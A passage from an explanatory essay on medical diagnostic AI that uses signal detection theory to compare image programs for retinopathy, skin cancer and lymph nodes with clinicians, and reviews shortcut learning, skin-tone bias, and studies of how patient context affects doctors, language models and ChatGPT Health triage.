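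A system that cannot request the next finding loses this gain. Landy describes an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the evidence it receives. Better training can bring a program closer to this ideal, but if the input is one finding with a d′ of 1, even the ideal observer errs 31% of the time in the toy clinic. The retinopathy program can partly get around this limit because its operator takes new photographs when the first ones are poor. A program that reads a finished emergency note cannot get more evidence unless someone builds it to question the patient or the doctor.

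### Images are noisy too

If visual specialties had low error rates because their signals were clean, experts would seldom disagree about images. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, tested this on pigmented skin lesions, after three opinions on Elmore's own biopsy had ranged from harmless to invasive cancer. They sent glass slides of 240 biopsies, in sets of 48, to 187 pathologists in ten American states. The pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms for each slide, so the researchers grouped the terms into five classes by the treatment each called for. Three experienced skin pathologists had already agreed on a class for every slide.

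The pathologists matched this panel on 92% of readings of plainly harmless moles and 72% of readings of thicker invasive melanomas. They did much worse on the cases in between, matching it on 25% of readings of moderately abnormal moles, 40% for severely abnormal moles and melanomas still confined to the top layer of skin, and 43% for thin invasive melanomas. When 118 of them read the same slides again at least eight months later, without knowing they were the same, they gave the same class 67% of the time.

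The test was harder than daily work because it contained far more borderline slides, and the pathologists had only one slide per patient, with no extra stains and no colleague to consult. In ordinary practice, where 83% of such biopsies are plainly harmless, Elmore and colleagues estimate that the panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. The large share of harmless biopsies makes pathologists look more accurate overall, just as the large share of normal scans does for radiologists in the surveys of radiology.

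We can calculate d′ for three image tasks from published counts if we assume bell curves of equal spread. The last column shows the result of applying each d′ to the toy clinic.

| Image task | Missed | False alarms | d′ | Toy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garland's radiologists: chest film abnormal or not | 30% | 2% | 2.6 | 10% |
| Retinopathy program: disease or not | 13% | 10% | 2.4 | 12% |
| Elmore's pathologists: invasive melanoma or not | 31% | 4% | 2.3 | 12% |

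All three tasks have a d′ far below 4.1, and their error rates in the toy model lie within the 10 to 15% that Berner and Graber gave for most non-visual fields. The estimates are rough, because pooling readers with different thresholds lowers d′, and so does using a set of harder cases. Emergency medicine has no comparable figure because its surveys mostly report missed disease without false alarms. But a program for one of these tasks earned regulatory approval, so AI can succeed on images without an exceptionally clean signal.

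The source of the noise may matter more than the amount. Landy separates randomness in the outside world from randomness in the observer, and *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) describes plenty of both in radiology. Few appearances point to a single disease. The same abnormal stretch of bowel on a CT scan, for instance, can mean poor blood supply, infection or inflammatory bowel disease. When expert radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread abdominal CT scans, they disagreed with one another on more than 30% of them and with their own earlier reports on more than 25%. In most studies, 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice an abnormality, often one that is obvious in hindsight. For example, a skilled specialist twice missed a swallowed coin on a chest film.

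The coin was already in the picture. A program that examines every pixel with the same attention can remove much of the observer's noise without new information about the patient. But if an emergency doctor has not asked whether the pain runs into the back, the program has no comparable information to recover.

### Cleaning the reference standard

Researchers also remove noise from the reference diagnoses before they score an image program against them. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experts to classify digital slides of 792 suspicious lesions from German university hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The panel's verdict differed from the original hospital pathologist's in 14.9% of cases, so a program that matched every panel verdict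 would score only about 85% against the hospitals' diagnoses. A program trained on wrong labels also learns the errors.

Expert panels also have their own thresholds for diagnosing cancer. The eight experts labelled between 19% and 29% of the lesions invasive melanoma, and the most experienced expert had the highest share. That expert also settled the 72 lesions (9%) on which fewer than five experts agreed, and 37 of them entered the reference standard as invasive melanoma. The reference diagnosis for those 72 lesions therefore depended on one person's caution.

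The choice of categories also affects measured accuracy. *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions* describes an AI system trained and tested on the 240 biopsies from Elmore's study, with the three-expert consensus as the correct answer. Its developers merged the two mildest classes because they had few examples and both classes carry very low risk. The merger is medically reasonable, but it removes the distinction on which the pathologists did worst. Applying it to the 8,976 readings in Elmore's study raises the pathologists' agreement with the panel from 52% to 62%, with no change in the readings themselves. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reports a test on 100 prostate biopsies in which a deep-learning system did at least as well as the typical pathologist, again judged against a three-expert consensus.

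Emergency departments have no simple equivalent of this cleaning, because a panel cannot repeat the conversation with the patient. It can only wait to see what happens, and by then the disease may have changed.

### Noise, missing information and missing standards

Croskerry and colleagues use "noise" for three obstacles that need different remedies. In the strict sense, noise is variation in the available evidence or in how readers interpret it. Sharper images, more consistent readers, averaged opinions and more training examples all help with it. Much of the difficulty in diagnosing pigmented moles comes from this kind of noise, and deep learning is well suited to it.

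Information is missing when nobody has collected the evidence that would decide the case. Ten experts who read the same incomplete note may agree and all be wrong. From more incomplete notes, a program could learn which diseases are likely on average, but not which one this patient has. The remedy is to ask, examine, test or wait, which means improving how the doctor's next step is chosen.

Psychiatry has both obstacles, and it also lacks reliable biological tests or scans to check its diagnoses, which rest on descriptions of behaviour that a committee of experts has sorted into categories. A d′ needs two groups that someone can tell apart by independent means, so the 0.25 in the toy table is not an estimate of how well psychiatrists recognise illness. A panel could make the labels more consistent, and a program could learn to reproduce them, without either getting closer to the cause of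 a patient's distress. Better evidence would have to come from outside the interview, such as from a biological marker or from how patients with the same label fare over the following years. Melanoma pathology has a milder form of the same problem. Elmore and colleagues used a panel because no biological reference standard existed for these lesions, and they called for molecular markers to support pathologists' visual judgement.

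## Tests on images of the eye, the skin and tissue

Between November 2015 and January 2017, deep-learning programs matched specialists at finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, telling skin cancers from harmless growths, and spotting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The researchers had already dealt with much of the noise in these diagnoses, either by collecting several experts' grades for each image or by confirming the diagnosis with a biopsy or a special stain. These methods explain a good part of the success, and some of the drop in accuracy when such programs were used on different images.

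### From graded photographs to a yes or no

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) used 128,175 photographs from screening clinics in the United States and eye hospitals in India to train a program to detect retinopathy. Three to seven people from a pool of 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph on a five-step severity scale. The program had to decide whether the patient needed referral, defined as having moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. The team deliberately included a high share of abnormal images, so 28% of the training photographs met the standard for referral, compared with 8% of the American photographs later used to test the program.

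The program is a convolutional network, which runs the same small pattern detectors over every part of a picture. Its early layers combine neighbouring pixels into local features, such as a dark spot, and its later layers combine those into a prediction about the whole image. The team took a network already trained to sort everyday photographs into object categories and continued training it on retinal images, which was quicker and gave better results than starting from random weights. They used four-fifths of the photographs to adjust its 22 million weights and the remaining fifth as a tuning set. They stopped training when the AUC on the tuning set peaked, because a network of that size will otherwise start to memorise its training images. The finished program averages the outputs of ten such networks.

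For each photograph, the program gives a number between 0 and 1. Using only the development images, the team chose two thresholds for raising an alarm. One matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and the other, meant for screening, aimed at a sensitivity of 97%. They then ran the program on new photographs, 9,963 from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists voted on each photograph. The AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French one. The table shows the results at both thresholds for the 8,788 American images clear enough to grade, 683 of which warranted referral.

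| Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% | 66 | 150 | 80% |
| High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% | about 17 | about 535 | 55% |

Both rows give a d′ of about 3.4, so the program separates the two groups equally well in each and differs only in caution.

The ophthalmologists in this comparison had also cast the votes that made up the reference standard, so each reader's score partly measured agreement with their own vote. All eight gave the same verdict on 86% of the American images that did not need referral, but on only 20% of those that did. A majority vote corrects individual mistakes, but Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their program may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. Another 1,158 American photographs were too poor to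 grade fully. When the team counted poor photographs as needing referral, as a cautious clinic would, specificity at the screening threshold dropped from 93.4% to 84.0%.

They also retrained the network on smaller samples to see how much data it needed. Performance levelled off at around 60,000 images, about 17,000 of which showed disease that warranted referral. Extra grades for each training image made little difference, but results got worse when the tuning images had only one grade each. A network seems able to learn from somewhat noisy labels as long as the labels used to measure its performance are accurate. The team concluded that repeating the result on another kind of image would take tens of thousands of abnormal cases and, unless the disease was unmistakable, several expert opinions on each test image.

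### Skin lesions, with two answers or nine

Photographs of skin vary more than photographs of retinas in zoom, angle and lighting. To handle this variation, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, gathered 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases from 18 online collections and Stanford's hospital. They used the same network design as the retinopathy team, again trained first on pictures of everyday objects. During training they rotated, cropped and flipped each image, so the network trained on hundreds of versions of it.

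Many of the 2,032 diseases had too few pictures to learn from. Dermatologists arranged all the diseases in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and an algorithm divided the tree into 757 training classes of manageable size. The program calculates the probability of melanoma by adding up the probabilities of all the melanoma subtypes. Training on the narrower classes and combining the results worked better than training directly on a few broad categories.

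The comparison with doctors used only lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. At least 21 dermatologists looked at each of three sets of images and said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. One set mixed the most common skin cancers with seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. Another mixed melanomas with ordinary moles, and the third did the same with images from a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument held against the skin. The program's AUC was above 0.91 on all three sets, and most of the dermatologists did worse than the program at some threshold.

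Each of those tests allowed only two answers. In a harder test, the program sorted images of every kind of skin disease into nine groups with similar treatment. It got 55% right, and two dermatologists got 53% and 55%. With three groups (harmless growths, cancers and everything else), it got 72% right and the dermatologists 66% each. Esteva and colleagues treated these results as inconclusive because many of the images had been labelled by a dermatologist without a biopsy. The program did at least as well as the dermatologists, but both were far less accurate than "dermatologist-level" suggests to a lay reader.

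### Lymph nodes against the clock

To see whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists examine thin stained slices of the armpit lymph nodes under a microscope. The CAMELYON16 challenge was an open competition to do this by computer. Its organisers collected slides from 399 patients at two Dutch hospitals. They gave entrants 270 slides with every deposit of cancer outlined, and held back 129 for the test, 49 of them with cancer. Pathologists checked the outlines, and when a slide looked doubtful or free of cancer, they added an antibody stain that picks out tumour cells. The reference standard therefore drew on evidence beyond the visual judgement of the profession it would be used to assess, unlike the standard for the retinal photographs.

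Twenty-three teams entered 32 programs. The best, from Harvard and MIT, had an AUC of 0.994, and the top five averaged 0.960. Eleven pathologists were asked to read the same 129 slides in about two hours, which is under a minute a slide. They averaged 0.810, and the best reached 0.884. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, took some 30 hours (about 14 minutes a slide) and reached 0.966.

The time limit lowered the pathologists' sensitivity but had little effect on false alarms, which occurred on fewer than 2% of the cancer-free slides with or without the limit. The pathologist who worked without a limit found the cancer on 94% of the slides that had it, compared with 63% for those who worked under one. Nearly all of the difference came from small deposits. The pathologists under the limit caught 93% of the slides with a deposit of 2 mm or more, but only 38% of those with nothing larger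 than 2 mm. Because a program does not run short of time, the comparison with hurried pathologists favored it.

The two-hour limit seems fair, since nobody in a working hospital can spend 14 minutes on every slide, and trials with four other pathologists had suggested that two hours was realistic. The rest of the test was less like practice. Dutch pathologists must order the antibody stain for any node that looks clear, and they examine several slices of the node, whereas the test allowed one slice and no extra stain. The organisers also included unusually many small deposits, which pathologists tend to miss, although most nodes in practice contain no cancer. A hospital that bought the winning program should therefore expect a smaller gain than the gap between 0.994 and 0.810.

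The 19 best entries all used deep learning, but using it did not guarantee a good result. Other deep-learning entries ranked as low as 29th, and the weakest program overall scored 0.556, barely better than guessing.

### The retinopathy system in primary care

These three tests all used stored images. The trial of IDx-DR, the retinopathy system that the FDA authorised in 2018, instead enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where the regular staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Abràmoff and colleagues set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and reported 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. The system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33% to 73% against the same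 grading scale. The product is still on sale as LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA's first ever clearance*.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, with an AUC of 0.980. In signal detection theory, that AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. The trial's adjusted figures give about 2.5 (the raw counts gave 2.4), so the error rate in the toy clinic rises from 7% to 11%. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the fall. The reading centre used wider, stereoscopic pictures, so it could see disease that the system's photographs did not contain. Professional photographers took the reading centre's pictures, while office staff took the system's. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, whereas laboratory sets tend to favour clear cases. The first reason concerns the reference standard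 and the other two concern the clinic, so only part of the fall is a loss of performance.

Staff also had difficulty taking the photographs. Only 65% of participants had four usable photographs at the first attempt, about 20% needed three retries, and 24% needed drops to widen the pupil. The system gave no result for 33 people because their photographs remained poor, and ten of them had the disease. Another 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

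IDx-DR also differs from the 2016 program in having separate detectors, each of which looks for one mark of the disease. The detectors learned from more than a million small patches of retina. Abràmoff and colleagues expect this design to make the system less sensitive to small changes in the picture, since it looks for the signs that ophthalmologists already use. Its accuracy in the trial did not differ detectably by sex, race or site, although specificity was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas reflect more light and the reflections can be mistaken for fatty deposits.

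### Why these tasks suited the method, and what they left out

Apart from IDx-DR's staged design, very little had to change between the eye, the skin and the lymph node. The same family of networks worked for all three. Esteva and colleagues remark that the method does not depend on the type of image and should extend to other specialties that have enough examples, and it did extend to other types of image. The input was always a single file, which the program and the doctors both received. Screening programmes and archives already held thousands of pictures, and an expert could label one in minutes without meeting the patient. The possible answers were fixed in advance, and a biopsy, a stain or a panel could settle which was right.

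No such set of examples exists for the woman with chest pain. Her hospital has plenty of old records, but each covers only what one doctor happened to ask, and its final diagnosis may reflect what happened after treatment began. More computing power would not turn those notes into 128,000 comparable examples with clean labels.

The study designs also left out information that matters even in the visual specialties. Esteva and colleagues note that a dermatologist's impression draws on "contextual factors beyond visual and dermoscopic inspection", but their test gave the dermatologists none. In that sense, the test fairly compared how well the AI and the dermatologists read a single image, but not how well they could assess a patient.

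A system that chooses from a fixed list of answers can miss a disease that isn't on the list. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. A patient told they have no diabetic retinopathy could easily assume their eyes are healthy. The CAMELYON16 programs learned to tell breast cancer from normal lymph node tissue, and might miss a lymphoma or an infection on the same slide.

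Disease is also far more common in test sets than in clinics. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a test on 100 dermoscopic images in which a commercial network caught 96.2% of the cancers and cleared 68.8% of the harmless lesions. The 64 dermatologists who judged the same images caught 77.1% and cleared 69.5%. If the network kept its rates on Esteva's dermoscopy sample, in which 64% of the lesions were melanomas, 85% of its alarms would be right. In the larger archive that supplied the sample, 9% of the lesions were melanomas, and only 23% of the alarms would be right. Melanomas probably make up an even smaller share of the lesions a family doctor sees.

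None of the three landmark tests followed patients after the program had read their images. Gulshan and colleagues said that further research would have to establish whether their program was feasible in a clinic and whether it improved care. Flagging a retina helps the patient only if the patient gets a follow-up appointment and keeps it, which depends on the clinic.

### When the images change

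A network uses whatever features separate the classes in its training images, including some unrelated to disease. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of how this ink affects a melanoma network marketed in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin, then cropped the ink out of the marked images.

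| Version of the picture | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The AUC hardly reflects the problem, because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left their order much the same. But the threshold did not change, so more than half of the moles now scored above it. The researchers suspect that marked lesions in the training pictures were mostly melanomas, so the network learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Cropped pictures gave better results than untouched ones, which suggests that other things around the lesion were also misleading the network.

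Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. *Why Retrospective Performance Does Not Ensure Clinical Utility* (2026), a review of radiology AI, collects cases in which the shortcut was a clue to where an image came from. Programs that seemed to recognise Covid-19 on chest X-rays had relied partly on signs of which collection an X-ray belonged to. A pneumonia program's results varied between hospitals, and it may have been using clues to which hospital an image came from. In a systematic review, most radiology programs did worse on outside data than on their developers' own. Testing a program on held-back images from the same hospital can't reveal such a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

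Some of these failures come from dividing the data carelessly. If slices of one patient's brain scan end up in both the training set and the test set, the program can score well by recognising the patient. Esteva and colleagues guarded against the same problem in skin images by grouping all images that seemed to show the same lesion and keeping each group in a single set.

Hospitals stain the same tissue slightly different colours and digitise it on different scanners, and pathologists read the slides without noticing the difference. The Harvard and MIT team's first CAMELYON16 entry had an AUC of 0.923. Their second, winning entry added a step that standardised the staining and reached 0.994, and the organisers attributed much of the improvement to that step. The training and test slides came from the same two hospitals, so the challenge did not test how well the winning entry would work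 at a third.

A program can stay accurate when it moves to a new hospital. Gulshan's program performed almost as well on French photographs as on American and Indian ones. On the French photographs its specificity was 98.5%, and its sensitivity at the stricter threshold was 87.0%, down from 90.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its training pictures had come from hundreds of clinics with many makes of camera. Variety in the training set looks like the best protection against a loss of accuracy, but it is expensive to collect.

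### Skin tone or disease mix

Most public collections of skin pictures show light skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) built a test set with a range of skin tones, many uncommon diseases and a laboratory diagnosis for every lesion. The AUCs of leading programs were 29 to 40% lower on this set than their developers had reported. The journal version, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), added that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Dermatologists often supply the labels that programs learn from, so their errors enter the training data. Further training on the new pictures closed the gap between light and dark skin.

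The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found a smaller effect in the same direction, with an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that accuracy was highest in specialist settings and lowest on smartphone pictures.

Skin tone and disease tend to vary together, which makes it hard to tell which one explains a change in a model's performance. A clinic whose patients have darker skin may also see more eczema, ringworm and scabies, and fewer melanomas, than the clinics that supplied the training images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes the same problem in dermoscopy research, where pigmentation, lesion type, body site and photographic method can seldom be separated.

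Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate them. They compared a network trained only on images of skin cancers and moles with three more broadly trained ones: DermLIP and MONET, which learned from skin images paired with text, and DINOv3, which learned from ordinary photographs. They kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category so that common diseases don't dominate.

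| Network | Growths, mostly familiar (8 classes) | Mostly rashes and infections (7 categories) | Same, with only ten labelled examples per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancers and moles | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The cancer network was not far above chance on diseases outside its training, since guessing among seven categories would give 0.14. It did worse on them than a network with no medical training. Kunwor and colleagues also checked, without using a classifier, whether pictures of the same condition were close together in each network's internal representation. In the cancer network they barely were, so new labels alone could not fix the problem. According to the researchers, narrow training discards the visual detail that distinguishes eczema from ringworm, because that detail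 does not help with moles.

On a separate set with similar diagnoses across skin tones, the gap between the best and worst tone was 0.10 to 0.18, and no single tone was always worst. The paper concludes that disease mix matters more than skin tone. I would not rely on comparing the sizes of the gaps, since the two tests had different numbers of categories and the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 pictures in each group.

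The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that training a skin cancer program on more pictures of dark skin will not, by itself, prepare it for a clinic where many patients have rashes.

### Broader training and the position in 2026

DermLIP, MONET and DINOv3 are foundation models, networks that developers train once on a very large and varied collection and then adapt to particular tasks. A clinic that can't label thousands of pictures might manage seventy. With that many, shown in the table's ten-example column, the two dermatology models did at least as well as with the full training set. Scores of about 0.4 are still far from usable, but Kunwor and colleagues kept the networks frozen, and further training of the whole network might raise the scores.

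Pathology foundation models apply the same method to tissue. Developers train them on large numbers of slides, mostly without diagnoses, and then fit a small classifier for each cancer. This eases the shortage of labels that held back work on rarer tumours. Laboratories still stain and scan slides differently, however, and *Why Retrospective Performance Does Not Ensure Clinical Utility* argues that neither foundation models nor multimodal models can replace independent testing where they are used.

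General multimodal models, which accept both images and text, are not limited to a fixed list of answers as the 2016 designs were, but they can still inherit bias from their training images. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, which found it significantly less accurate on melanoma in darker skin. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

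Image programs in 2026 are highly accurate on questions and pictures like those they trained on. Their accuracy on others is much less certain, and regulators have seldom had evidence about it. Developers had prospectively tested, on patients enrolled for the purpose, only 33 of the 717 radiology devices with available FDA documentation up to June 2024.

Most programs also still assessed a single image when Science News published *AI could take medical imaging to the next level*. In the article, Cornell researcher Mert Sabuncu objects that "there's this whole clinical history that needs to be accounted for". His group trained a model on women's successive mammograms that was more than 80% effective at distinguishing those who would develop breast cancer within five years from those who would not.

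## Experiments that add or remove the patient's context

Sabuncu's complaint that image programs ignore the patient's history suggests that the whole pattern arises because programs do well where a single image holds most of the evidence. If so, doctors and models should make better judgements when given more information about the patient and worse ones when given less. Several teams have tested this by keeping the cases the same and changing only the information a doctor or model was given.

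### Skin lesions with and without the patient's details

Haenssle, Fink and colleagues (2018, *Man against machine*) showed 100 dermoscopic images to 58 dermatologists, 30 of them experts. The dermatologists judged each lesion first from the image alone, then again with clinical information and further pictures. The network, trained on more than 100,000 images according to Medical Xpress' *Man against machine* (2018), had only the dermoscopic image both times. In *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), Haenssle and colleagues repeated the comparison with 96 dermatologists, a wider range of lesions and a commercial network. The extra material in that study was a close-up photograph, the patient's age and sex, and the site of the lesion. The table gives the averages and the d′ values calculated from them.

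| Judge and information | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: dermatologists, image only | 86.6% | 71.3% | 1.7 |
| 2018: dermatologists, with details | 88.9% | 75.7% | 1.9 |
| 2018: network, image only | 86.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 |
| 2020: dermatologists, image only | 89.0% | 80.7% | 2.1 |
| 2020: dermatologists, with details | 94.1% | 80.4% | 2.4 |
| 2020: network, image only | 95.0% | 76.7% | 2.4 |

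Details about the patient helped the doctors in both studies. In the toy clinic, the gain would lower the error rate from 20% to 17% in the 2018 study and from 15% to 11% in the 2020 study. In 2018 the network, which had no details about the patient, still did better than the average dermatologist. In 2020 the network and the average dermatologist were level, and experts who had the details made the right decision in 88.5% of cases, compared with 84.0% for the network.

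Some of the gain may not come from the patient's details. The dermatologists always saw these second, so they had another chance to look at the lesion, and one of the additions was a second picture of it. But age, sex and body site are a small part of what a dermatologist would learn in a consultation, which could also reveal whether the mole had changed. The wording of the question also mattered. With the image alone, the 2020 dermatologists were right 80.1% of the time when asked whether the lesion was benign or malignant, and 84.0% of the time when asked what they would do about it. Haenssle and colleagues concluded that comparisons based on a single image are inadequate because dermatologists train to combine several sources of information.

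### Clinical history and AI advice for radiologists

Neither skin study gave the doctors the network's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied both the patient's history and the AI advice to measure the effect of each. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read each chest X-ray either alone or with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), an AI program's probability for each abnormality, or both. They used a slider to rate how likely each abnormality was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard for the 324 patients.

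The program had learned from 224,316 X-rays and had no other information about the patients, partly because written notes are expensive to collect. American privacy law requires someone to check them by hand before researchers can build a large collection.

Having the patient's history moved the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the reference standard. Their average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gain was less than 0.01. The five specialists had also read the histories, which made anyone else who read them more likely to agree with the specialists. The result held under several other ways of building the standard, including one that used the other participants' answers.

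The AI's advice did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18.3% closer to them. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when the AI's probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

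To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given AI score is among people with the disease than among people without it:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

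Someone who reasoned perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that counted only what the AI's score added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated its score as independent evidence, although both judgements came from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows why the second mistake is the harmful one. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The program gives 50%. If only 10% of such patients have the disease, that score taken by itself multiplies the odds by nine. A radiologist who gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by three and ends at 43%. But the program's score came from the same shadow. If the score adds only enough information to multiply the odds by 1.5, the right answer is 27%, and the radiologist is now further from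 it than before seeing the score. Giving the AI too little weight could never do this on its own, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, but not far enough.

Perfectly combining the two judgements would have given an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone. The radiologists fell well short of 0.88, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do better to send most cases either to the program or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with the program's advice. Their participants read old cases on a test site, so the calculation may not hold in a department where radiologists use the same program for years and learn when to trust it.

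### A whole case and a conversation about it

The patient's history helped a little with reading chest X-rays. Context matters far more when the input is a description in words, because someone has to decide what to include.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups were each given a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches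 and their own knowledge.

The models were also tested alone, with the full scenario in the prompt. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition was named.

| Point in the process | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages during a conversation with a participant | 66 to 73%, depending on the model |
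| Participant's final answer after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing a course of action, and only about 43% of those answers were right.

Information was first lost when participants described the case to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Participants had the complete scenario to read, but they left details out because they did not know which ones mattered. Doctors interview patients largely to get around that problem.

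The models also mishandled the information they did receive. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Two participants sent nearly identical descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was told to seek emergency care.

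The second loss, between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers, was even larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who tested a system only on simulated patients would therefore have missed the problem.

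The experiment took place in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. The newer models would probably ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores alone would lead to better results with users. Nobody in the study was ill, and a person with a real headache can report things that a scenario does not contain. The participants were also lay people, so the study does not show how much information a doctor would leave out when describing the same case.

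### Measurements that misled ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*) tested how well it judged urgency. They wrote each case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, and whether the message included an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the answer (an anchoring statement). The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

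Their main analysis covered 480 answers to cases with a single correct letter.

| Correct advice | Right with measurements | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 66% | 5% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 97% | 89% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86% | 68% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 44% | 53% |

Across all four levels, adding measurements raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 78%. Most of the gain came from mild cases, in which ChatGPT Health almost always advised too much care when given only symptoms. The measurements did not help in emergencies.

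The best-known result, that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from the bottom row. It reflects 33 of 64 answers about two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). In another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system always advised emergency care. Across all six scenarios, the rate was 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies are counted. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy says the system did well in textbook emergencies and struggled with more nuanced ones.

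Without blood results, ChatGPT Health sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department all 16 times. When given results that met the diagnostic criteria, it advised waiting a day or two in five of 16 answers. Its explanations cited the normal potassium and kidney readings as reassuring, and one of them named ketoacidosis as the most likely diagnosis. In the asthma case, its explanations gave weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, even though the carbon dioxide level and the breathing test pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

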